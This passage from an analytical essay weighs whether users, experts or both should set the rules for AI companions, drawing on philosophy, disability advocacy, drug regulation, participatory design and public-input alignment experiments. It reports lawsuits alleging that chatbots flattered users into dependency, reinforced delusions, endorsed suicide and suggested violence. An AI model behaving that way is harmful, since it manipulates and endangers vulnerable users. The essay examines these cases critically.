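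The figures are hard to take at face value. Duchesne and Xu, who disclose that they belong to the campaign, recruited through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. They asked people to recall their earlier state months after OpenAI had first withdrawn the model, and anger at the withdrawal could easily have made people remember the good period as better than it was. The gap between the two groups may be more reliable than either average, since both groups came through the same channels, but respondents to a survey about accessibility could guess which result would help the campaign.

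Disabled people also disagree among themselves. Stimpunks, a disability-led group, declines to endorse or reject AI because its members range from those who say "there is no ethical way to use AI" to those who call it their most trusted companion. The group worries that sycophancy especially harms people who have often been told that their perceptions are wrong. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026), in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, explore the refusal of AI from a disability perspective and object that AI has been adopted rapidly and with little public input. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, has sued OpenAI after surviving a suicide attempt. He alleges that ChatGPT used what he had disclosed about his diagnosis and medication to draw him in further during a crisis, when it should have directed him to professional help (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with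 death*).

Applying "nothing about us without us" requires deciding who "us" is. Under the Committee's criteria, disabled people must lead and govern a disability organisation and make up a clear majority of its members, and the organisation should reflect the diversity of those it represents. The Committee distinguishes these organisations from those "for" disabled people, such as service providers, whose interests may conflict with those of the people they serve. A campaign to save GPT-4o may have many disabled members, but it brings together people who want one product back. Michael Lines would have no reason to join, though he has at least as much claim to a say about companions as its members do.

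### Individual choice within a safety floor, or a collective say

Letting users decide could mean that each adult chooses their own companion features above a safety floor, a set of minimum protections that no setting can switch off. It could also mean that users collectively set rules that bind all of them, through votes or elected representatives.

These premises support individual choice more directly than collective decisions by users. Andrea knows what Xander did for her, but that gives her no special insight into what a stranger with bipolar disorder needs. Mill's principle protects a person's control over their own life, and he feared the tyranny of the majority as much as that of officials. If heavy users voted for warmer defaults, other users could object on the same grounds that heavy users now raise against OpenAI. Individual settings also let disabled people disagree. Stimpunks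 members who rely on a chatbot every day don't have to reach agreement with members who refuse to use one.

A minimum set of rules can also be consistent with the argument for letting users decide, if it is justified by harm to others, the protection of children or soft paternalism. California's SB 243, which the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes as one of the first laws of its kind, has roughly this structure. Operators of companion chatbots must have a suicide prevention protocol and disclose that the user is talking to AI, and must also give minors regular reminders. Most of the limits that Eom's participants accepted would fit into such a set of rules.

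But users can choose only from the options companies offer. No setting would have let Andrea refuse the update that changed Xander, and no custom instruction could keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT after February 2026. Someone has to make decisions about defaults, updates, model retirements and minimum standards for all users at once, and these are the decisions companion users complain about most. The argument from self-advocacy supports giving users a collective role in them, for the same reason that disabled people wanted seats on the bodies that planned their services as well as control over their own daily routines.

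The case for letting users decide supports giving them a share in decisions about companion rules better than it supports giving them sole control. People who left after a companion harmed them also count as users, and so do the teenagers who will come of age under whatever defaults current users pick. A body drawn from user forums would miss most of them. Some decisions also depend on facts that no user can learn from experience alone. A user with bipolar disorder may know very well what their own mania feels like, but setting minimum protections for millions of accounts requires knowing which patterns in a conversation tend to come before a crisis, and how often interrupting at that point does more harm than good.

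## The case for letting experts decide

Defenders of expert authority over AI companions want people with professional knowledge of mental health, child development or manipulative design to set the limits within which adults choose, even when heavy users object. Experts would not have to approve each adult's choice of chatbot. Defenders can draw on four arguments. First, a choice made in ignorance or under dependence may not be fully voluntary. Second, companies profit from attachment and help create the demand they cite. Third, nobody can detect a rare, severe harm from their own experience alone. Fourth, most societies already let experts withhold medicines from patients who want them.

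### Choices made in ignorance or under dependence

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a version of soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). On his account, the state may stop an adult from harming themselves only if the choice is substantially non-voluntary, or if the state must intervene briefly to find out whether it is. Ignorance, coercion, compulsion and judgment impaired by illness or drugs all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree and required more of it for choices that are more dangerous or harder to reverse.

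A person's choice to spend an evening in romantic role-play with an AI companion deserves respect even if they understand little about language models. But if the same person is about to stop taking antipsychotic medication because the companion agreed that the doctors were lying, the stakes are much higher and their grasp of the facts is much worse. Feinberg would therefore allow the companion to break character and press them to ring the clinic.

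Much of the current litigation is about what people knew. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly on the charge that the company made unfounded claims of safety for harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so (AP, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). If the states are right, some adults confided in ChatGPT because they were falsely assured it was safe. Even Mill could have supported making the company correct that assurance, since those adults would then be freer to choose.

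Dependence is harder to treat as a loss of voluntariness. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), which the psychiatrist Allen Frances co-wrote, warns that vulnerable users become emotionally dependent on companions and describe them as addictive and irreplaceable. But people also describe their spouses as irreplaceable, and this doesn't show that they stay married involuntarily. A user who has repeatedly tried to cut down and failed would be better evidence that use is no longer voluntary. To restrict companions on Feinberg's grounds, an expert has to show that a user is in this condition, or that enough users are to make a general rule fair to the rest.

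Frances and his co-author concede that companions can relieve loneliness, help older people organise their days and let people with social anxiety or autism practise conversation. They ask that users understand the risks before opting in, that chatbots regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human, and that children have strong age protections. For adults, these measures are almost entirely soft paternalism and would leave a well-informed person free to keep a companion.

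Feinberg's argument gives no reason to hold someone back once they understand the risk and still want the companion. It would allow a warning, a waiting period or a check-in after a month of heavy use. It would allow OpenAI's "Respect real-world ties" rule, which no adult can waive, only if adults could not become informed enough to waive it, or if the company had no workable way to tell which adults were informed enough.

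### Companies that profit from attachment

Expert critics often reply that it is naive to take users' wishes as given, since the companies helped produce them. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) develop this into a theory by adapting the literary scholar Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, in which the thing a person desires is an obstacle to their flourishing. A companion offers intimacy and connection, and users can become deeply attached to it. But the product's structure rules out a reciprocal relationship that respects their autonomy, so the attachment can't give them what they hoped for. Muldoon and Parke attribute this partly to emotionally manipulative design and argue that the products turn intimacy into a commodity.

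Suppose a man subscribes to an AI companion because he is lonely. It is always available and never seems bored, so he turns down a few invitations, and after a year he has fewer friends and needs the companion more. If the company surveyed him then, he would truthfully say that he could not do without it. The company could cite his answer as proof of benefit, even though its product had created some of the need. Trials and surveys are needed to find out how often this happens, but if it happens at all, user demand is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks.

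Advertising would sharpen the conflict of interest, because companies would be paid for recommendations that users might trust as they would a friend's. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), a law article, treats conversation with a companion as a distinct setting in which people expect intimacy, trust and validation, and objects to companies making in-app advertising a normal part of it.

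Economists had a similar dispute long before chatbots. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if producers create the wants they satisfy, they can't justify production by pointing to those wants. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that almost all wants beyond food, shelter and sex come from other people. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, and novelists help create demand for their work, but this doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek's reply works against the cruder claim that a preference counts for nothing because a company encouraged it. It is a weaker defence of design that bypasses a person's judgment, such as a companion that begs the user not to log off.

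This argument is a good reason to distrust the company as a judge of what its users want, and it supports limits on what companies may build. The #keep4o movement, which distrusts OpenAI for its own reasons, would presumably agree with the critics on the first point. But the argument doesn't establish that clinicians should decide instead, and it raises doubt about any expert whom the company selects and can dismiss.

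### Harms too rare for one person to see

Suppose a companion feature leads to a death or a psychotic episode in one user out of every 100,000. Among 800 million users, the #keep4o movement's estimate for ChatGPT, that would be 8,000 people. But an enthusiasts' forum of 10,000 members would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of them, and someone who had died could not post about it. Every member could report honestly and accurately that the feature was safe for everyone they knew. Finding the pattern requires records from a very large number of people, which individual users can't collect.

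Lawsuits have made some possible cases of harm public. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. In another case, a chatbot on the same platform allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering one's parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' claims, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

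A larger group of cases concerns ChatGPT. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. They also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The family of Adam Raine, who was 16, says ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for his death.

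Raine's age has shaped public discussion of these cases, but many of the dead were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages in the five wrongful-death claims that the lawyers first asked the court to join: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. An age limit would not have kept the three adults away from ChatGPT. Not every user came for companionship, either. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His family alleges that the model acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics and helped him schedule posts to appear after he died.

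Some alleged harms also reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over a murder-suicide to go ahead separately from the California cases. The judge said that a company's duty to warn depends on which risks it knew of, and that the known risks of self-harm may differ from those of harm to others, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reported. If a chatbot feeds a user's delusions about a relative, restricting it to protect the relative isn't paternalism.

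No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. A central dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product, to which strict liability for defects can apply, or a service, as OpenAI maintains. In Garcia's case, a federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features, but it was deciding only whether the claims could proceed. The eight states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users and build dependency. Bernard and Hendrix note that, with an earlier suit by Florida, nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel.

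Complaints are one-sided, and even perfectly accurate ones could not establish how dangerous ChatGPT is. Roughly nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If 800 million ChatGPT users resembled the world's population, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some would leave distressing transcripts. Those transcripts can show that a model responded terribly to someone in danger, which is reason enough to change how it responds. But researchers need to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT to learn whether it raises the number of suicides or lowers it by helping people through bad nights. Users therefore can't measure rare harms from their own experience, though experts may not have measured them either.

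### The comparison with medicines

For as long as there have been drug regulators, patients have wanted medicines that experts would not let them have. In the 1970s thousands of Americans with cancer wanted laetrile, a substance made from apricot kernels, and some sued for access to it. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the law's requirement of safety and effectiveness protected terminally ill patients too. Most people now accept that a patient who feels better after taking a medicine might have felt better without it, and that a regulator may require trials before a company sells it.

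Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug sold as Tysabri, is a closer comparison because it worked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers withdrew it, after a few patients developed a rare, often fatal brain infection. Researchers who examined the trial patients estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over a year and a half of treatment. Patients who had been walking better knew it, but they could not have learned about the infection from how they felt. Many of them asked for the drug back at a public hearing in March 2006. An expert committee recommended its return, and that June the FDA allowed it back on condition that doctors enrol every patient in a monitoring programme and explain the risk.

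The experts in this case found a danger that patients could not see, and kept the drug from them for more than a year. But they didn't try to decide how much risk an informed person should accept to keep walking. For AI companions, the example would support monitoring, warnings and a temporary suspension when a serious danger appears. It would count against a permanent ban on a feature that informed adults still want.

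Companions also differ from medicines in ways that make expert control harder to justify. A drug like natalizumab had to pass trials before anyone could buy it, while companies release companions first and researchers study them afterwards. A drug's chemistry stays the same, but a model update can change a companion in an afternoon, so a trial of last year's version may no longer apply. And because companions work by talking, an American agency that licensed them as it licenses drugs would have to defend its decisions about what adults may hear. In the Garcia case, the court allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, though it was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

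### Where hard paternalism comes in

The arguments so far mostly concern people who lack information or control. A harder case is the adult who has read the warnings, has no difficulty stopping and wants an affectionate companion anyway. An expert who wants to restrict this person for their own good has to rely on hard paternalism.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends laws that protect people from their own bad choices. She cites research on cognitive bias, which suggests that ordinary, healthy adults regularly choose badly even when they have the facts. They give too little weight to the future, expect to be luckier than others and stick with whatever they are already doing. Conly concludes that if a law stops people from defeating their own long-term goals and does more good than harm, respect for autonomy is not a good enough reason to reject it. She would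 ban cigarettes because most smokers want long and healthy lives more than they want to smoke.

Conly wants to correct people's means but leave their ends alone, so her theory is less hostile to companion users than it first appears. A woman might hope to marry and have children but keep putting off dating because her companion is easier company. If companions reliably had this effect, Conly could support limiting them to help the woman carry out her own plans. But Andrea, the autistic businesswoman whom Hollis interviewed, valued her friendship with Xander for itself. An expert who told her that human friendship was better would be correcting her ends, which Conly's argument does not support.

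Much of the expert case doesn't depend on Conly's defense of hard paternalism. Rules against deception or manipulative design restrict the seller, and rules that protect children or third parties don't depend on a competent adult's own good. Warning users about a rare harm and pausing to check on someone in crisis are both soft paternalism. A rule needs hard paternalism to justify it when it makes no exception for informed adults solely because the companion is bad for them. Sometimes experts refuse the exception because no company can reliably tell informed adults from people in crisis. The rule then restricts informed adults to protect someone else. That can be fair, as speed limits are fair to good drivers, but it depends on how much the informed adults lose and how well the rule protects the people it is for.

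### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT was a practical test of expert advice. On 14 October 2025 Altman announced on X that verified adults would get it in December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for the many users without such problems, and that new safety tools allowed the company to relax the restrictions. He presented the change as part of a principle of treating adults like adults, and after criticism he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world."

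Altman had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Some were frustrated, partly because OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI only hours before. The *Journal* also reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. This is the conflict of interest that Muldoon and Parke would predict, though an argument from users' freedom can be sound even when the person making it stands to profit.

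OpenAI's expert council started with eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction (Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names them). Their published biographies describe professional expertise, and none presents a member as a representative of companion users. OpenAI kept the final say, writing in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". A later version of the page lists six members, without Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, and gives no reason for the change.

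In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and the members reportedly all objected. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would get around the age checks. One member cited users who had died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to ChatGPT, and feared that the new mode would amount to a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead regardless.

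These objections need different justifications. Keeping minors out requires no paternalism towards adults, and there was strong evidence that minors would get through. OpenAI's system for estimating age had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would let through some 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could lower the rate by treating every doubtful account as a minor's, but then more adults would have to prove their age. The worry about dependency applies to adults themselves. Soft paternalism would justify warnings and perhaps a delay, but permanently refusing erotica to a well-informed adult for this reason would be hard paternalism.

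OpenAI continued with its adult mode after January, but postponed the launch in early March. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, cited internal concerns and technical problems, and maintained that it would still release the mode. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had put the project on hold indefinitely and had discussed scrapping it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* summarises the reasons. Investors thought the risk too high for the likely reward. Employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission, and some had warned that the mode could lead to compulsive use and increasingly extreme content, and could displace real relationships. The age checks remained unreliable, and engineers were struggling to permit erotica while blocking scenes of abuse.

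It is hard to credit the council with the outcome. Its unanimous objection did not change OpenAI's stated plan in January, and the plan stalled only after staff, investors and engineers had given the company other reasons to wait. The most likely sign of the council's influence is that OpenAI now wants long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it proceeds, since attachment was one of the council's main concerns. But employees had raised much the same concern, so the company might have reached this position without the council. If the age checks had worked and investors had been keen, OpenAI would probably have launched the mode despite the council's objections.

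OpenAI doesn't seem to have revived the plan since. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, still described it as under study with no launch date, and ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests. The experts got the result they wanted, at least for now, though they had no power over the decision. Users who wanted the mode had no power over it either, and OpenAI had not created a council for them.

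### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Even if the council was right about everything, its members would not necessarily be entitled to decide. A doctor may know that her neighbour's diet is killing him, but that does not entitle her to lock his fridge. The philosopher David Estlund makes this objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he imagines an ordinary person answering an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy.

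Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what should be done. But he argues that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. No particular list of wise rulers will meet that standard, because whoever draws it up, people can reasonably suspect that its members share a bias nobody has yet identified. A heavy user might grant that psychiatrists understand psychosis far better than users do, and still suspect that people who spend their working lives with patients will see illness in any unusual attachment. Even if that suspicion is mistaken, it supports Estlund's objection as long as it is reasonable.

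Defenders of expert authority can reply that it rests on a legal mandate as well as knowledge. The FDA's scientists can keep a drug off the market because Congress gave the agency that power, which it can also take back. A legislature that voters can remove could give experts on AI companions authority in the same way. This answers Estlund, but the authority then comes from the voters, and experts exercise it on their behalf. OpenAI's council has no such mandate, since OpenAI chose its members and nobody outside the company can replace them.

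A company can also argue that it isn't ruling anyone. This argument is persuasive when the company declines to build something new that other companies sell, such as an adult mode. It is weaker when the company removes something people have built part of their lives around, or when a few firms follow the same advisers and users would have no alternative.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offered a more ambitious defence in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that someone has legitimate authority over a person, roughly, when that person would do better at what they already have reason to do by following the authority's directions than by relying on their own judgment. For example, a walker who wants to cross a glacier safely has good reason to obey the guide. On this view, expertise can help give someone authority, so Estlund's fallacy is not always a fallacy. But Raz excluded matters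 where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Choosing a spouse is a natural example, since few people would want someone else to choose for them, even someone with a better record of choosing well.

The case for letting experts decide therefore depends largely on whether having an AI companion is more like taking a medicine or choosing a friend. Expert critics tend to treat it as exposure to a product with side effects, while heavy users tend to describe it as a relationship. Both can be right about the same chatbot. When a user in a manic episode asks whether to stop sleeping, the model's reply can do harm much as a drug can, and the user, looking back, would probably favour following a clinician's rule. When an adult who is well asks for a companion that says it loves them, the choice is much more clearly one of those that Raz set aside.

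Experts could agree to make the first kind of decision and only advise on the second. But many of the disputed rules involve both. The rule "Respect real-world ties" depends partly on whether certain relationships with a model reduce people's desire for human company, which researchers can study. It also depends on how much human company a person ought to want, and clinical training doesn't qualify anyone to decide that for someone else.

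## The case for users and experts deciding together

Many rules about companions depend both on facts that researchers can study and on what users want from their own lives, so some people want users and professionals to write the rules together, with votes for each group. The idea has precedents in Scandinavian workplaces and American drug trials, where outsiders won real influence over technical decisions. AI companies have also asked the public about their models' behaviour, but have given the public much less influence.

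### What workers decided in Scandinavia

In participatory design, the people who will live with a system share in decisions about it. The practice grew out of trade-union politics. In the early 1970s, Norwegian employers were introducing computers to plan production, and the Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the Norwegian Computing Center to find out what this would mean for its members. Kristen Nygaard, co-inventor of the programming language Simula, led the project. He and his colleagues first planned to write reports for the union, but came to think that reports would change very little. They decided instead that the project's results would be whatever local unions did, with its help, to gain influence over technology at work.

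Union members studied the planning systems in their own factories, drew up demands and bargained over them. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers agreed that employers had to tell workers about planned computer systems early and in language a non-specialist could follow, and that workers could elect a "data shop steward" to represent them. Management still made most of the final decisions, but the workers chose what to investigate, what to ask for and who would speak for them, and their employer had to negotiate.

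The UTOPIA project (1981 to 1985) brought workers into the design process. Newspaper typographers feared that computerised page layout would destroy their trade, so the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union joined researchers in Sweden and Denmark to design software that would use the typographers' skills. Because few typographers could judge a technical specification on paper, the group built mock-ups from plywood, cardboard and slide projectors, and the typographers laid out pages on them. When they couldn't do something they needed to do, the group changed the mock-up.

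An interviewer would have asked the typographers what they needed and then decided alone what to build. Eom and colleagues' interviews with companion users had the same limit. However seriously the researchers took the answers, the participants only supplied evidence, and nobody had to negotiate with them about what followed from it.

The Scandinavian record is mixed. Journalists, whose work the new layout systems would also change, were not partners in UTOPIA, and desktop publishing later took over much of the typographers' work anyway. The workers also had unions, labour law and the power to strike, whereas companion users can cancel a subscription, which is a weak threat if they are a small share of customers and can't take the companion with them.

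### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, graded such arrangements in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by how much power citizens had over the result. The examples in the right-hand column apply her eight rungs to AI companions.

| Rung | What happens | An example with AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on a committee to win their support | A company convenes users to applaud a decision it has already made |
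| 2. Therapy | Officials treat people who complain as people who need a cure | A company answers objections to a model's removal with coping tips |
| 3. Informing | Officials announce what will happen | A company posts a retirement date |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for views but needn't act on them | A company runs a survey or a feedback form |
| 5. Placation | A few chosen citizens get seats, but others can overrule them | A company adds two users to its advisory council |
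| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials share decisions under rules neither can change alone | Users, professionals and the company vote on defaults |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats or a veto | Users have a majority on the body that sets defaults |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Users own and operate a companion service |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Her example of therapy, one of the bottom two, came from Pennsylvania, where a hospital doctor sent a father home with his seriously ill baby, who died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care sessions for parents. Something similar happens when a companion user complains about a company's decision and people respond only by asking about the user's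 mental health, although a user who needs help may still have a valid complaint.

The ladder measures power, so it can't show whether a decision was good. Citizen control would be a poor way to detect very rare harms. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for writing the rules of publicly funded AI models, calls for every scheme to be explicit about which rung it occupies and why, but doesn't claim that any rung is the right one.

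### How AIDS activists got votes on drug trials

In the 1980s, American AIDS patients moved several rungs up this ladder. The sociologist Steven Epstein told their story in *Impure Science* (1996). The FDA approved the first HIV drug, AZT, in 1987, and for many people a trial was the only legal way to get any other. Many trials gave some patients a placebo, barred participants from taking other medicines and enrolled few women or people who injected drugs. Some patients secretly broke the rules by having chemists test their capsules, or by pooling their pills with other participants so that everyone would get some of the real drug.

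The protest group ACT UP besieged the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 and demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990. Its members also taught themselves virology and statistics. They argued that patients cheat when a trial's rules are too harsh, which makes the data wrong, so a trial that patients are willing to follow is both kinder and better science. Some statisticians already favoured trials that resembled ordinary medical practice, and they became allies.

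The government's network for AIDS drug trials then opened its meetings and gave patients' representatives voting seats on its committees, which Arnstein would probably have called partnership. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and more often let them take other medicines. A scheme called the parallel track gave people who couldn't join a trial access to some experimental drugs, starting with ddI in 1989. The scheme began before the activists had votes, so protest and sympathetic scientists deserve part of the credit. The activists also had unusual leverage, because no trial can run without volunteers.

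The activists were not always right. In 1993 Concorde, a British, Irish and French trial, found that starting AZT early did not help people live longer, and some activists who had campaigned for rapid approval concluded that they had settled for weak evidence. The following year the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA to require a larger trial before approving a new drug, saquinavir. Other activists were furious. Epstein also describes a growing distance between the activists who had mastered the science, many of them educated white gay men, and others in the movement, including women with different priorities.

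Companion users could improve research in much the same way. If researchers asked heavy users to give up their companions for a month, some would refuse, and others would quietly open an account elsewhere. Users could predict this and suggest a design that people would follow, such as varying how warm the companion is. But doctors and patients in the AIDS trials agreed that patients should live longer, whereas users and critics of companions disagree about what a good result would be. They might disagree, for example, about whether a companion has helped a user who feels less lonely but sees fewer acquaintances. So before anyone collects data, users would need a say in what the trial measures.

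### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to write principles for a language model. They recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They screened out anyone who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, but did not seek out people who used AI companions.

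Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, which left 275. Software sorted the voters into two groups by their patterns of opinion. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, so a statement needed strong support in both groups to reach the cut-off of about 0.723. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72 and narrowly missed it.

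The researchers turned the winning statements into 75 principles and trained a model on them. They trained a second model in the same way on the constitution Anthropic then used for Claude. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the second model in all nine categories tested, and disability was among the categories with the largest improvements. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics.

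Anthropic's constitution included a principle that the model should prefer the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user", and the public's had no such principle. The public wanted the model to be as friendly as possible, but also to choose the response that "least leads a person on". A heavy user could cite the friendliness principle, and an expert critic could cite the one against leading people on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve. Neither constitution dealt specifically with erotica, though the public's included a principle against sexual harassment of users. A proposal that AI should have emotion failed for lack of support.

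The missing rule about relationships does not show that the public approves of companions, because nobody asked participants that question directly. The sample was also too small to represent heavy users. If one adult in a hundred was a heavy user, a sample of a thousand would have included about ten. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the winning principles would govern the model even for people who had voted against them. The scoring method gives minorities some protection, but only if the software detects them as a group, and it would probably place ten people in one of the two larger groups.

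Anthropic adopted very little of this in its products. *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's summary of the project, presents it as an experiment. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic credited the project with one new principle, about being understanding of and accessible to disabled people. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Abiri (2026) complains that the much longer constitution of January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment and uses none of its lessons. Abiri also treats the roughly 50% overlap between the two earlier constitutions as 50% divergence. That overstates the disagreement, since two lists can differ because one group never thought of a topic. Abiri is more persuasive in arguing that a company can be transparent about its rules without having any authority from the people who live under them.

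On Arnstein's ladder, the participants came close to delegated power over the experimental model, because their votes determined its principles under a formula the researchers had chosen. Their influence over Claude itself reached only the level of consultation.

### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI sought a range of ages, backgrounds and levels of AI use, but it did not specifically recruit companion users. Each participant read 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

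That figure is only as reliable as the reasoning model's reading of a document that can often be read in several ways, as OpenAI points out. It also averages over many topics, while disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes and decided which to accept. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, lists one change that OpenAI adopted, clearer wording to allow political content written for a broad audience. OpenAI turned down two others that many participants had supported, which would have allowed political messages tailored to individuals and erotica for consenting adults. It considered the tailored messages too dangerous, and said that erotica matched its earlier intentions but needed more research and product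 work. LLMBase, an AI news site, concluded that organisations adopt public input more easily when it agrees with values they already hold.

OpenAI had a reasonable objection to treating the support for erotica as decisive, because participants judged each reply in isolation, without weighing erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way, and it could have gone back to the same people with evidence about both risks and asked whether they still agreed. It didn't check its final proposals with them either. When the company shelved adult mode in March 2026, the people hoping to use it had no formal way to object. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) observed that the decision seemed to please everyone except them.

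The survey hardly covered companionship. OpenAI's researchers later listed the parts of the Model Spec that had inspired the requests. The list includes empathy and the restriction on erotica, but nothing about relationships with the model. Two months after the survey results came out, OpenAI published the version of the Spec that contains "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI had also said that it was less likely to adopt public proposals that ranked higher in its order of authority, and this rule ranks at the top. The survey was a consultation, and it gave the public least influence over the kind of rule that companion users most want to change.

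### Successors in 2026

OpenAI's researchers returned to the survey data in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which presents the reasons behind people's preferences as about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 requests. They tested the criteria with 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey. People preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

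The CoVal dataset has a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a short one, which keeps at most four compatible criteria per request. A lonely participant's criterion that the model not keep sending people to a therapist could remain in the full version, but the short one favours what most people wanted. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge this and offer CoVal as a research tool. They announced no change to the Model Spec, so CoVal gave participants no more power than the original survey did.

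Public projects have made similar plans. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model whose developers wrote a charter of 11 articles, including one on being clear about what an AI is and is not, and surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed. They plan to open the charter to wider participation. Beltoft and colleagues propose going further. In their Danish example, a deliberative body would keep revising the constitution. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, found that efforts to make AI alignment more democratic did not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". None of these projects reserves places for heavy users of companions.

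### Who would represent companion users

A random sample of the public contains too few heavy users, while a campaign such as #keep4o consists almost entirely of them. The UN disability committee's *General comment No. 7* distinguishes organisations of disabled people from organisations for them, which offers a way to start sorting out who can claim to speak for users. By analogy, a forum run by companion users could claim to speak for its members, but a psychiatrists' association or a companion company could not, however much either cares about them.

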